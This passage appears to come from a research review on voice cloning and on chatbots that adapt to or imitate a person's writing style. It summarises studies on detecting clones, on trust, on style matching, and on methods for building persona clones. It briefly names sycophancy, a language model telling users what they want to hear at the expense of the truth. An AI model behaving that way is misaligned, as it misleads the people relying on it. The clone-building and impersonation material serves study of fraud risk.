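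What people know about a speaker may also change how they hear the voice. The review *Behind a Voice There is a Speaker* suggests that someone who believes a speaker is aggressive could hear the same tone as more hostile than they would from a stranger. This is a hypothesis, based partly on research on faces. If it is right, a listener who thinks their daughter is calling may hear distress in a cloned voice even if the clone conveys emotion poorly.

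People recognise the voice of a friend or partner more reliably than one they learn in a laboratory. In *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (Kanber, Lally and colleagues, 2025), 26 participants heard new clips of spontaneous speech and said which of three people was talking. One was a friend or partner, one had a voice they had been trained to recognise, and one had a voice briefly introduced to them just before the test. They were right 98.9% of the time for the friend or partner, 87.6% for the trained voice and 85.4% for the new one.

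The team scanned the participants' brains during this test. Responses to the friend's voice varied more between clips than responses to the other two voices did, although the team had expected them to stay much the same. This may be because people take in more detail from a voice they know, such as the speaker's mood.

Someone who hears that much detail in a friend's voice has more chances to notice a clone's mistakes. But they have also heard that friend with a cold, half asleep or in tears, and may assume a clone sounds odd for a similar reason. Kanber and colleagues played only real speech, so their results can't show which effect is stronger.

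### Does the clone pass as the person?

In most experiments, listeners who don't know the speaker compare two clips. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) cloned the voices of 220 people in the United States with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. In their identity study, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person had spoken both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were synthetic.

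When both clips were real recordings of one speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone, the median fell to 83%. For pairs of different people with similar voices, the median was 11%, so listeners were not just answering "same" to everything.

Tang and Groh collected 124,876 judgments on 9,800 pairs of clips for VIPBench, and their clones seem to do much worse, with 41% of responses rejecting the match between a clone and the speaker it copied. The two studies look less contradictory when their other results stand beside these:

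| Answered "same" | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (share of all responses) |
|---|---|---|
| One person, two real clips | 100% | 69% |
| One person, a real clip and a clone | 83% | 59% |
| Two people, two real clips | 11% | 26% |
| Two people, a real clip and a clone | 4% | 27% |

Tang and Groh's listeners also made far more mistakes about real speech, so most of the difference between the studies comes from the recordings. Barrington's speakers recorded a series of short answers for one research project, probably with the same microphone. Tang and Groh took their clips from interviews and podcasts, where a public figure may sound relaxed in one clip and formal in another. When both clips came from different parts of one recording, their listeners answered "different" only 9.5% of the time, compared with 31% for real recordings from different occasions. According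 to *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers*, people seem to find it harder to recognize that two different-sounding clips are of the same person than to tell similar-sounding people apart.

The tasks also differed in other ways. Barrington's clones repeated things the speaker had said in other clips, while Tang and Groh's read out random sentences from podcasts. When Tang and Groh paired two different people, they matched them by sex, age group and regional or ethnic variety of English, which made the voices easier to confuse.

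Tang and Groh also used a newer commercial cloning system, Cartesia's Sonic 3, and nothing suggests that it was worse. Barrington and colleagues' statistical model implies that replacing a real clip with a clone cut the odds of a "same" answer by about 63%, while Tang and Groh's percentages imply a cut of about 35%. The study designs differ too much to rank the two systems by these figures, but the figures show that 41% is a poor measure of how far clones fall short of real speech.

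Clones also vary a lot in how convincing they are, which averages don't show. In Tang and Groh's data, some clones were accepted by nearly everyone and others were rejected by nearly everyone. A majority of listeners answered "different" for 26% of the pairs with a clone of the same speaker and for 17% of the pairs of real recordings from different occasions. An impersonator can generate several versions of a message and keep the best, so results for the average clone probably understate the risk.

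Some speakers may be easier to imitate than others. Barrington's listeners were more likely to say that two recordings came from the same person when the voices were men's. The team suggests that cloning systems may have learned from too few women's voices and so copy them less faithfully. But the analysis combined pairs containing clones with pairs of real recordings, so the difference may have nothing to do with cloning. The evidence on accent is clearer. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* cites experiments with cloned voices in which differences in accent influenced decisions about whether two voices were the same person's. Since cloning often flattens regional accents, a clone of someone with a strong accent is probably less likely to fool people who know them.

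Software may be easier to fool than people. When speech models scored two of Tang and Groh's clips as highly similar, listeners were less likely to answer "same" if one clip was synthetic than if both were real. A bank's automatic voice check could therefore accept a clone that a human clerk would hear as someone else.

### What friends hear that strangers miss

People react quite differently to a clone of a friend's voice than strangers do. They compare it with years of memories, while a stranger can only compare one clip with another. In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's voice for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. Another 47 people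 who knew neither speaker rated the same voices.

The strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. People who knew the voices rated the clones lower than the recordings, or at best equal, on trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. Both groups heard the same audio, so the difference must come from the listeners. Rosi and colleagues suspect that strangers like a clone's more standard accent and delivery, while people who know the speaker notice which features of the voice are missing.

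People who knew the voices gave higher ratings to clones they thought sounded more like the speaker. If the likeness caused the higher ratings, better cloning should narrow the gap between clones and recordings. But people who liked a clone for some other reason may also have been more generous about the likeness.

Friends may still be vulnerable to impersonation despite this result. Participants knew they were judging voices and heard real recordings alongside the clones. Someone who answers the phone hears only one caller claiming to be a friend and has no recording to compare. A clone may also sound slightly less trustworthy than the friend but still be recognizable as them.

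It also matters whether the listener believes the friend is speaking. Kuch and colleagues, who gave animated characters known voices, distinguish three effects such a voice might have. In identity activation, the voice reminds people of its owner. In trait transfer, people also credit the character with some of the owner's qualities. In person reconstruction, the strongest effect, they respond to the character more or less as they would to the owner.

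Participants rated the real person from memory, then rated the character twice, once with that person's voice and once with an unknown one. If the owner's personality carried over to the character, the character's ratings should have been closer to the real person's when it used the known voice. In the study with a lecturer's voice, this happened for likability and agreeableness. The average gap in likability was 1.96 points on a seven-point scale with the lecturer's voice and 2.56 with the unknown one. In the larger study with online creators, this happened only for extraversion, where the gap was 1.02 points with the known voice and 1.19 with the unknown one.

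That one result is weak because the larger study tested eight qualities separately, at the usual 5% level, without correcting for the number of tests. If the voice had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Extraversion could plausibly carry over, because listeners infer it largely from how loudly and energetically someone speaks. But the pattern changed from one study to the other, as chance findings tend to do.

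In the larger study, 17 comments mentioned recognising the known voice, often with remarks about how it differed from the original. Five comments described the unknown voice as natural or pleasant, compared with only one for the known voice. This fits with what Rosi and colleagues found, since listeners can compare a cloned voice with the original only if they know the original.

The clips were standard test sentences or trivia, made with older, freely available cloning systems, and lasted 14 seconds in the first study and 43 in the second. A better clone that talked the way the real person does might carry over more of that person's reputation. Still, the studies are evidence that a company can't give a product someone's good reputation just by using their voice.

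### Telling synthetic speech from human speech

Barrington and colleagues ran a second study in which 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They knew what to listen for and had heard two examples of each kind. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones. Guessing would have scored 50%, and about a fifth of the listeners did no better on the clones.

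These figures are in line with a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, which covered 56 studies of how well people detect deepfakes and found an average accuracy of 62% for audio.

Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. The team's regression tables show the opposite sign for scripted speech, apparently because of a labelling slip. A follow-up with 30 people supports the text, with median accuracy of 77% for unscripted speech and 57% for scripted. The follow-up was too small to separate the effect of spontaneity from that of length. The team suggests keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions, which is sensible advice against a prerecorded message but less so against a fraudster who can type or speak replies through a clone.

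Many listeners said they relied on intonation, accent, breathing or background noise. All of them correctly classified six clips, all real, which contained background noise, mouth clicks and the occasional "um". But across all the clips, background noise made no difference to accuracy. Neuroscience News reports an experiment in which 80 people listened to ten voices and their clones through noise, and the clones were up to 13.4% more intelligible.

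People tend to judge AI-generated faces to be real more often than photographs of actual people, an effect psychologists call hyperrealism. Lavan and colleagues tested whether the same is true of voices. They compared the same 40 human recordings with two kinds of synthetic voice. One group of listeners heard clones of the 40 speakers, and another heard generic voices that ElevenLabs had generated from a description such as "young, female, British".

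Neither the clones nor the generic voices showed hyperrealism. On a realness scale from 0 to 100, clones scored 56.6 and human recordings scored 57.6, a difference well within chance. Listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the recordings as human. The generic voices were less convincing. They scored 44.7, against 64.0 for the human recordings they were compared with, and listeners labelled only 41% of them as human.

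Listeners nonetheless rated the less realistic generic voices as more trustworthy than the human recordings, at 57.9 against 53.8, a small but statistically significant difference. In the comparison with clones, the clones scored 58.9 and the human recordings 57.1, a difference that was not significant. Listeners gave these ratings before they knew any of the voices were synthetic, so they can't have been reacting to the idea of AI.

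The two experiments don't establish that generic voices gain trust and clones don't. The margin of error for clones runs from a loss of about half a point to a gain of 4.3 points, which includes the 4.15-point gain the team estimated for generic voices. Both experiments used the same human recordings, but the two groups of listeners rated them 3.3 points apart, and neither effect is large compared with that difference.

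### Sensitivity and bias

Percentages of correct answers are easy to misread. Someone who calls every clip fake will catch all the fakes, even if they can't tell real speech from fake. Researchers therefore separate *sensitivity*, which is how well people can tell real and fake speech apart, from *response bias*, which is their tendency to prefer one answer when unsure.

The calculation needs two rates. Let H be the share of fakes that listeners call fake, and F the share of real clips that they wrongly call fake. The function z turns each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher rates become positive and lower rates negative. Then:

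sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means listeners can't tell the difference at all. With this labelling, a negative c means they lean towards "fake", and a positive c means they lean towards "real".

The largest recent data set comes from an online game that Müller and Choong (2026) describe in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. Players hear a clip, decide whether it is real or fake, and immediately learn the answer. Half of the clips are real, and the fakes come from 138 speech systems. In 35,532 judgments, the 1,768 players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real clips.

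Müller and Choong publish these rates but not the sensitivity and bias, which are calculated here. H is 0.712, and z(H) is 0.56. F is 1 − 0.641 = 0.359, and z(F) is −0.36. Sensitivity is 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92, and bias is −½ × (0.56 − 0.36) = −0.10. Players were modestly able to tell fake from real and leaned slightly towards answering "fake". With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have correctly identified about 68% of each kind of clip.

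The same calculation puts the other experiments on a common scale. The first row shows an earlier round of the game, which Müller ran with Pizzi and Williams in 2021.

| Experiment | Right about synthetic speech | Right about real speech | d′ | c | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online game, 2021 | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.21 | 0.00 | None |
| Online game, 2026 (Müller and Choong) | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.92 | −0.10 | Slightly towards "fake" |
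| Clones (Barrington and colleagues) | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.73 | 0.09 | Slightly towards "real" |
| Generic AI voices (Lavan and colleagues) | 59% | 81% | 1.11 | 0.33 | Towards "human" |
| Clones (Lavan and colleagues) | 42% | 62% | 0.10 | 0.25 | Towards "human" |

These values pool the responses of all the listeners in an experiment. Lavan and colleagues calculated sensitivity for each listener and then averaged, which gave 1.30 for the generic voices and 0.10 for the clones, the latter not significantly different from zero. Their clones, made with plenty of source audio and careful editing, were probably close to the best available in 2024.

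The game's overall figure also overstates how well listeners detect newer fakes, because it mixes old speech systems with new ones. Players caught 75.4% of the fakes from one traditional family of systems but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. If players mistook real speech for fake at the same rate throughout, their sensitivity to commercial voices was about 0.65. Fraudsters are more likely to use a cheap commercial service than a research system from 2018.

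Players improved a little with practice, from 67% correct in the first five rounds to 71% after the fifteenth. Part of this gain may not come from practice, because most players soon gave up and those who stayed may have been better to begin with. Self-rated experts in information technology scored about four percentage points higher than everyone else. Age and native language made little difference.

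### Doubting real people

Between 2021 and 2026, players' accuracy on real speech fell by 8.6 percentage points, while their accuracy on fakes hardly changed. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recordings, not worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. They consider this loss of trust in genuine audio a bigger danger than deception.

The sensitivity figures support only part of this conclusion. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have called more clips of both kinds fake. With sensitivity still at 1.21, the suspicion needed to lower accuracy on real speech to 64.1% would have raised accuracy on fakes to about 80%. It stayed at 71%, so players had also become worse at telling the two apart. Lower sensitivity explains about 5 points of the 8.6-point drop in accuracy on real speech, and a greater readiness to answer "fake" explains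 the rest. The two changes nearly cancelled out for fakes, so accuracy on them barely changed.

Even this may read too much into the comparison. The real speech in the 2026 game came from three collections, two of which researchers released after the first game. If those recordings sound stranger or rougher, players would doubt them more even if their attitude to recordings in general hadn't changed. The players also chose to visit a website about spotting deepfakes, and the kind of people who did so may have been different in 2026. Müller works for both the Fraunhofer research institute and Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices. The data are public, so others can check the analysis.

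Lavan and colleagues have better evidence that good fakes make people doubt real voices, because they used the same real recordings throughout. Listeners who heard these recordings among generic AI voices labelled 81% of them as human. Among the more convincing clones, they labelled only 62% as human. In another experiment that mixed all three kinds of voice, the figure was 72%. The other voices must have made the difference. Listeners probably judge each voice against those they have just heard, and start to second-guess themselves when nothing sounds obviously artificial.

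The size of this effect outside the laboratory is unknown. At least half of the clips in these experiments were synthetic, and the participants knew that some were. Suppose instead that 10 calls in 1,000 used cloned voices, and that people judged them as the game's players did. They would catch 7 of the 10 clones and wrongly doubt about 355 of the 990 real callers, so only about one in 50 of the callers they suspected would be a clone. That many false alarms would be unworkable in daily life, so people presumably need much stronger evidence before they doubt a caller. If they are no better than the players at telling clones from real voices, they will also miss more clones.

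### Warnings and reassuring labels

People usually hear a recording with some idea of where it came from. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tested whether this affects their detection of synthetic speech. They asked 47 Americans to act as moderators for a fictitious social network and mark any part of a clip that sounded artificial. Of the 20 clips, five were genuine, five were fully synthetic, and ten were genuine speech with synthetic pieces spliced in.

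The team varied three things. Some participants read that they were evaluating a promising new technology, and others read that a malicious group was targeting the network's users. Before each clip, participants saw either a pleasant or an unpleasant picture. Half of the clips, chosen at random, carried a label saying they came from "a verified source".

None of these had a reliable effect on how much synthetic speech people marked, though they spent about half a minute less on clips that carried the label. But with 47 participants, the experiment could only have detected fairly large effects. People marked about three percentage points more of the synthetic speech when the label was absent, with a margin of error from roughly −1 to +7. For the warning about a malicious group, the margin was about nine points either way. Participants marked only 19% of the synthetic speech on average, so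 changes of that size would matter.

The task may also have hidden the effect of context. All participants were told to look for fabricated speech, so even those given the reassuring story were on their guard. A label could do more harm to someone who isn't looking for a fake.

Participants in this experiment marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech, but this figure can't be compared with the 60.8% or 71.2% from experiments in which people simply chose between real and fake. Here they had to mark suspicious passages by hand, and every unmarked fifth of a second was scored as if they had judged it genuine. Someone who flagged one odd word in a ten-second clip would have scored only a few per cent, despite having noticed something. When the team combined everyone's marks, all five fully synthetic clips were classed as partly synthetic. Erscoi and Kinnunen's estimate of sensitivity, 0.43,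 is easier to compare with other results, and it is also low.

Participants were also overconfident. Their average confidence was 71.5%, but the group's combined verdicts were right for only 12 of the 20 clips. Yet they rated the genuine clips the most expressive and least mechanical, and the fully synthetic clips the least expressive and most mechanical. Many seem to have sensed that a voice was slightly off without concluding that it was fake. Someone who has the same feeling on a phone call may well ignore it, especially if the voice sounds like someone they love.

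## Text that adapts to the reader's way of writing

People have recognisable writing habits, which change depending on whom they are writing to. Two people who exchange messages tend to adopt each other's words, sentence length and rhythm, which linguists call accommodation. According to communication accommodation theory, developed by Howard Giles and colleagues, people move towards a partner's way of speaking to show affiliation and away from it to keep their distance. *In CMC We Trust* (Scissors, Gill and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an American who starts to say "lift" while a British acquaintance starts to say "apartment".

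People also borrow words to make themselves understood. In older experiments, they reused a partner's words more when they thought the partner was a computer. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) attributes this to a belief that the computers were unsophisticated. If someone doubts that a computer knows many words, it makes sense to stick to the ones it has already used.

People sometimes seem to benefit from matching another person's language. Scissors and colleagues cite a study in which waitresses earned bigger tips when they repeated customers' orders word for word. But repetition also reassures customers that the waitress has the order right, so they may not have tipped more because she sounded like them.

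### Scoring a match in style

Language style matching compares people's rates of function words, which they choose with little thought. For one class of these words, the score is:

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a and b are the shares of each person's words that belong to the class. If pronouns make up 12% of one person's words and 8% of the other's, the score is 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. Researchers usually average the scores for nine classes: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, conjunctions, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, common adverbs, negations and quantifiers such as "many". If these two people also scored 0.95 for articles and 0.50 for negations, their average over pronouns, articles and negations would be 0.75.

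The formula measures relative differences, so rare words count as much as common ones. Negation rates of 3% and 1% give a score of only 0.50, although the two writers differ by two words in a hundred. The problem is worse in short messages, because a message without any negation scores 0 against every message that has one.

A high score also doesn't show that anyone adapted. Two strangers who both write formal letters will score high before either has read the other's writing. To find out whether a chatbot adapts to its user, researchers need to know how closely its writing would have matched the user's if it hadn't adapted.

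### Matching without instructions

Language models adapt to the people they talk to, even without being told to. For *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen openly available models each take over one side of about 2,700 English dialogues from the sixth turn. The dialogues came from film scripts, radio interviews and a collection of everyday conversations. The researchers compared every reply with the original human line at that point and with a random line from the same collection.

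In 44 of the 48 combinations of model and collection, the model's function words matched the previous turn significantly better than a random line did. Models reused more of the previous turn's words than the human did in 79% of the combinations, and matched its length more closely than the human did in 62.5%. They matched its function words more closely than the human did in 10% to 56% of the combinations, depending on the word class.

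Part of this excess arises because the score counts leaving out the same words as a match. One large model rarely used quantifiers, for example, and most of the human lines had none either. Models with further training as assistants generally matched less than models trained only to continue text. Blevins and colleagues suspect that models continue a conversation in whatever style they find there because they learned from documents that keep to one style throughout, an explanation that requires no social motive.

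The replies in that study continued other people's conversations. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026), by the same researcher, examines real chats between people and ChatGPT in eight languages, with up to 5,000 per language. This time the measure separates the two sides of the conversation. For a given type of word, it takes the share of replies that use it when the previous message did, and subtracts the share of all replies that use it. If ChatGPT used a negation in 50% of all its replies but in 71% of its replies to messages containing one, the score would be 0.21, which is about what Blevins found for negations in English.

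| Who adapts to whom (English) | Function words, average | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its user | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| User to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People in technical-support chats | 0.020 to 0.022 | 0.103 to 0.104 |

ChatGPT adapted its function words about twice as much as its users adapted theirs, and its nouns about three times as much. It adapted more than its users in all eight languages. Users treated ChatGPT much as people treat each other.

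Subject matter probably explains much of the noun figures, since an answer about how to open a file will mention files whatever its style. Length may also contribute, because a longer answer has more chances to repeat the user's words. The English ChatGPT conversations contained about ten times as much text as the technical-support chats, for the same number of conversations and the same average number of turns. The function-word figures are better evidence of a match in style, but they are modest. A value of 0.068 means that a typical class of function word becomes about seven percentage points more likely after the user has used it.

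The chats came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) studied 1,319 English conversations with a later model, GPT-4o, and also found that the model adapts. It adapted mostly in its first reply and then levelled off, while users' pronoun use gradually became more like the model's. Blevins saw no consistent trend over the course of a conversation, but that study measured how strongly each message responds to the one before it, whereas Chen, Guan and Jeong measured whether the two sides grew more alike than random pairs.

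*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a 2026 conference paper, reports more mixed results from a larger data set of 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong. Users and chatbots converged in meaning about 77% of the time but diverged in language about 57% of the time. This doesn't contradict Blevins, because a chatbot can respond to its user's wording at every turn and still write in its own style. But it does suggest that users rarely see anything like a copy of their own prose.

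The evidence is weak that users' trust in a chatbot can be judged by how far their writing converges with its style, even though accommodation theory treats convergence as a sign of affiliation. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), people had to find an embassy on a map with help from either a friendly or a curt chatbot. The friendly one left people more satisfied with the communication. But users adapted only a few features of their writing to the chatbot they had, so they could evidently like a chatbot without adopting much of its style.

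### Evidence that matching wins people over

Metcalf, Theobald and colleagues at Apple tested this idea in *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants* (2019). They had 20 people talk to a voice assistant that a hidden experimenter controlled. The assistant matched only "chattiness", meaning how many words someone uses for a simple request. The experimenter scored each request from 1 to 5 and chose a reply at the same level. When asked about the weather, the assistant might answer a terse person with "74 and clear" and a talkative one with a remark about leaving the sweater at home.

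Participants' average rating of the assistant's trustworthiness rose from 4.0 before the session to 4.46 afterwards, on a seven-point scale. The increase was statistically significant, but it is hard to attribute to mirroring. Everyone used a chatty assistant and a terse one before the mirroring one, and no comparison group spent the same time with an assistant that didn't mirror. Participants also gave their first rating before using the experimental system, whose human operator probably understood them better than the real assistants of 2019 did. Half an hour with a working assistant might have raised trust as much without any mirroring.

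More recent support comes from a study of chatbots that match the user's personality. In three experiments reported in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) had people chat with two versions of GPT-4 or GPT-4.1 and then rate how connected they felt to each. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. In the third experiment, 100 people filled in a personality questionnaire, then chatted with one chatbot that took on their own profile and another that took on its exact opposite. Participants felt more connected to the chatbot with their own profile (d = 0.57, a medium-sized difference), and 64% rated it above the other.

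However, a chatbot with the opposite personality is a poor comparison. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable and calm, so their opposite will often be disagreeable and anxious. The mirrors wrote many more positive messages and fewer negative ones. Agreeable participants also preferred their mirror most strongly, as we would expect if people simply like pleasant chatbots. Giving each participant a chatbot that mirrored someone else would have shown how much of the preference depended on the match.

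The first two experiments avoid this problem because every participant met the same two chatbots. More anxious people felt closer to a chatbot that wrote anxiously (a correlation of 0.30), and more extraverted people felt closer to an extraverted one (0.28). But calmer people didn't feel significantly closer to the calm chatbot than anxious people did, and introverts had no special liking for the introverted one.

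The rating scale was also biased towards the hypothesis. Castiello and colleagues measured affiliation by averaging ratings of six statements, two of which were about whether the chatbot felt similar to the participant or different. Anyone who noticed the match therefore raised the score, whether or not they liked it. In the extraversion experiment, the effect came mainly from those two statements.

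None of this work measured trust. *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves*, a summary for general readers, suggests that mirroring could increase trust in settings such as healthcare. Similarity-attraction makes that hypothesis reasonable, but people can feel close to a chatbot and still check its advice.

Hackney and colleagues found no preference for cloned voices with a matching personality, but those voices all read the same passage. These chatbots wrote their own replies, and an "extraverted" chatbot that keeps bringing up adventures makes its personality far more obvious than a lively reading of a set text can. Text may therefore be a better medium than voice for matching personalities.

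People may also value adaptation they asked for. *Generative Confidants* (2026) describes how people come to trust chatbots that they use for emotional support. When one user wrote "lol thank you", the chatbot began its reply with "LOL". Other users' chatbots called them "mate" or "brother". In interviews, users said that a chatbot's ability to follow their instructions and feedback was an important reason for trusting it. These users had already chosen to confide in a chatbot, so the findings may not apply to sceptics. A chatbot that changes its tone on request also shows that it understood the request, which may matter more than the new tone.

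### A chatbot that adapted and was less satisfying

The most direct test of style matching found no benefit. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) randomly assigned 162 Americans to one of two versions of a companion chatbot for ten-minute conversations. About half used a version with a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the rest, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages before every reply and turned the result into an instruction for the model, such as to adopt a casual and social tone. Participants didn't know which version they had.

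People were less satisfied with the adaptive chatbot (d = 0.35) and found it less personal and less humanlike. They even rated it lower for adapting to the way they talked, at 3.74 on a five-point scale compared with 4.14 for the fixed version (d = 0.48). The difference in trust narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

The findings about satisfaction and humanlikeness are tentative. Brandt and Wang tested seven outcomes, and none of the differences between the two styles would survive a standard correction for that many tests, though such corrections are overly strict when outcomes overlap as much as satisfaction and engagement do. The rating of adaptiveness was a separate question with a stronger result (p = 0.003). The experiment gives no evidence that covert matching makes people trust a chatbot more.

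Brandt and Wang's explanation is that the adaptive chatbot kept changing its style from one reply to the next, so it seemed to have no stable character. This could easily have happened with short messages. Five of them might contain 60 words, and five pronouns would be a rate of about 8%. One more pronoun would raise the rate to 10%. If the rate was near the software's boundary between "casual" and "formal", a single word could have changed the chatbot's tone.

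But the experiment didn't test this explanation. The team didn't vary how quickly the style changed, and they describe their account of the mechanism as exploratory. An obvious check would have been their questionnaire, which asked participants whether the chatbot had used a consistent style throughout, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

The experiment is also harder to interpret because, on average, the two chatbots matched their users' function words about equally well. The fixed version's match declined during the conversation while the adaptive version's held steady, and the gap between the trends was roughly 0.06 on the LSM scale over ten turns. If the averages were equal, the fixed version must have matched better at the start, when people were forming their first impressions. Participants who called it more adaptive may have noticed this closer early match.

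The studies of unprompted matching suggest why the averages were so close. The "fixed" chatbot was still a language model that could read the user's messages, and such models pick up their users' way of writing without being told to. Brandt and Wang therefore compared a chatbot that matched by itself with one that also received a new instruction before every reply, and had no chatbot that didn't match.

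Friendliness could also explain the result. The fixed version was instructed to be friendly, while the adaptive version's tone depended on the user, so someone who wrote in clipped, impersonal sentences may have received similar replies. Derner and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a friendly chatbot than with a curt one, even though neither adapted to them. Adaptation could therefore have reduced satisfaction by sometimes making the chatbot colder, without making its character seem unstable.

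The design can't show what would happen with a steady match, in which a chatbot learns the user's style once and then keeps to it. That would keep the chatbot's character consistent, and it is closer to what GPT-4o seems to do, if most of its adaptation happens in the first reply. A better test would use four chatbots. Two would keep a constant style, one based on the user's earlier writing and the other on another participant's. The other two would follow the same two people's writing but change style each turn. If instability is the problem, both changing chatbots should do badly. If resemblance helps, the chatbot that keeps the user's style should do best.

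Brandt and Wang favour giving users visible control instead. Participants who designed a picture to represent the chatbot reported more rapport than those who picked a ready-made one (3.96 against 3.53 out of 5), but not significantly more than those who had no picture. The advantage may therefore come as much from dull ready-made pictures as from the pleasure of designing one.

Matching may also suit some people more than others. Brandt and Wang cite earlier studies in which matching made a chatbot seem more trustworthy, particularly to users with a considerate and less involved way of talking. Such a benefit could be hard to see in an average over all users.

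### Matches that accompany distrust

An average over all kinds of words can hide a similar problem. Scissors and colleagues studied 62 pairs of strangers who played an investment game from separate rooms and could exchange instant messages after every five rounds. In each round, a player divided 60 tokens between a private account, which doubled them, and a shared market, which tripled them and split the proceeds equally between the two players. If both invested everything, each received 180 tokens. If one invested everything and the other kept everything, the investor received 90 and the other player 210. By the researchers' definition, players betrayed their partners when they invested less than they expected their partners to invest.

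They then compared the 15 pairs with the fewest betrayals with the 17 pairs with the most. In the trusting pairs, partners' use of optimistic words rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.43), as did their use of leisure words such as "game" and "play" (0.53). In the distrustful pairs, neither correlation appeared. Instead, these partners matched each other's negative emotion words (0.59), which the trusting pairs didn't do. Pairs who repeated each other's noun phrases and emoticons also betrayed each other less, though emoticons were rare.

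Both groups matched the length of each other's messages about equally well, so a broad measure of similarity could have missed the contrast. LSM would also miss much of it because it leaves out emotional words.

These are correlations, and distrust may have shaped the language rather than the other way around. A player who suspects cheating complains, the partner complains back, and the transcript fills with matching negative words. The team also compared many kinds of words in a small number of pairs, so some of the differences are probably chance. The contrast in negative words is large enough to take seriously, but it can't show that an angry reply would have destroyed existing trust.

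The practical question for a chatbot is whether to match an upset user's tone. Scissors and colleagues advise against returning an angry user's negative language, and the anxiety experiment by Castiello and colleagues partly supports this. On a scale from −2 to +2, participants overall rated the calm chatbot 0.61 for affiliation and the anxious one about −0.20, and they wrote more negative messages to the anxious one. Anxious people minded the anxious chatbot less than others did, but that is a weak reason for a chatbot to sound anxious when its user does.

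### Matching a style and agreeing with an opinion

A chatbot can write like its user and still disagree with them. Suppose someone types "no way driverless cars are safe lol". The reply "eh, depends where they're driving tbh" matches the style but not the opinion. "You are correct that autonomous vehicles present serious hazards" agrees with the user in a more formal style. If the chatbot agrees only to please the user, that is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth.

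Researchers sometimes conflate style matching with sycophancy. Blevins and colleagues predict that humanlike style matching will lead people to trust unreliable models, but the evidence just before this prediction is about sycophancy. People who accept a bad answer because it confirms their opinion might not accept one merely because it uses the pronouns they use most.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, show that agreement can affect trust without any matching of style. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that either sided with the user or always presented both sides. In each case, it either praised the user or kept a neutral tone. When the tone was neutral, siding with the user made the chatbot seem more authentic (4.09 against 3.71 on a seven-point scale), and people trusted it more as a result. When the chatbot praised the user, siding with them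 made it seem less authentic (3.55 against 4.03). The praise came from a fixed instruction and didn't copy anyone's way of writing, so the experiment separates agreement from flattery but doesn't test style matching.

This distinction also affects the evidence from personality mirroring. A chatbot given an agreeable person's profile will probably agree with that person more often than a chatbot given the opposite profile. Castiello and colleagues let the conversations run freely and didn't control for agreement, so some of the closeness people felt to the chatbots that mirrored them may have come from hearing their opinions confirmed.

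## Text systems that write as a particular person

A persona clone has to sound like a particular person, often someone the reader knows, while a chatbot that matches its reader's style only has to sound agreeable. Suppose a father texts his daughter to ask whether he should sell his old car. A convincing imitation of her reply would use her spelling and punctuation, and would also reflect what she remembers about the car, what she thinks of his driving, and whether she tends to answer directly or put the question off. A clone therefore has to reproduce writing style, remembered facts, opinions and typical decisions, and systems that do well at one of these often do badly at another.

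Friends seem to recognise each other's writing mostly by style and personality. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had ten groups of three friends play a text-based guessing game. In each round, one friend questioned the other two without knowing which was which. One of the two wrote naturally, and the other pretended to be that person. Most groups said they had relied on word choice, typing habits such as typos and emojis, and how organised or sociable the writer seemed. They rarely mentioned opinions. The questioners picked the right player in 17 of 30 rounds, which could easily be luck. But the rules banned personal questions unrelated to the set topic, which a suspicious friend would probably ask first.

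### How developers build a clone

The simplest way to imitate a person's writing is to put samples of it into a language model's prompt and ask the model to write in the same way. A retrieval system also searches the person's old messages before each reply for passages related to the conversation and adds them to the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the person's writing.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on about 73,000 messages from ten years of one volunteer's private conversations. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where brevity and informal phrasing matter. Retrieval and a related memory system helped more with questions about opinions and tastes. When asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model gave a short reply that sounded right, while the retrieval system named *The Lord of the Rings* in a less personal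 style. Combining fine-tuning with retrieval or memory worked best.

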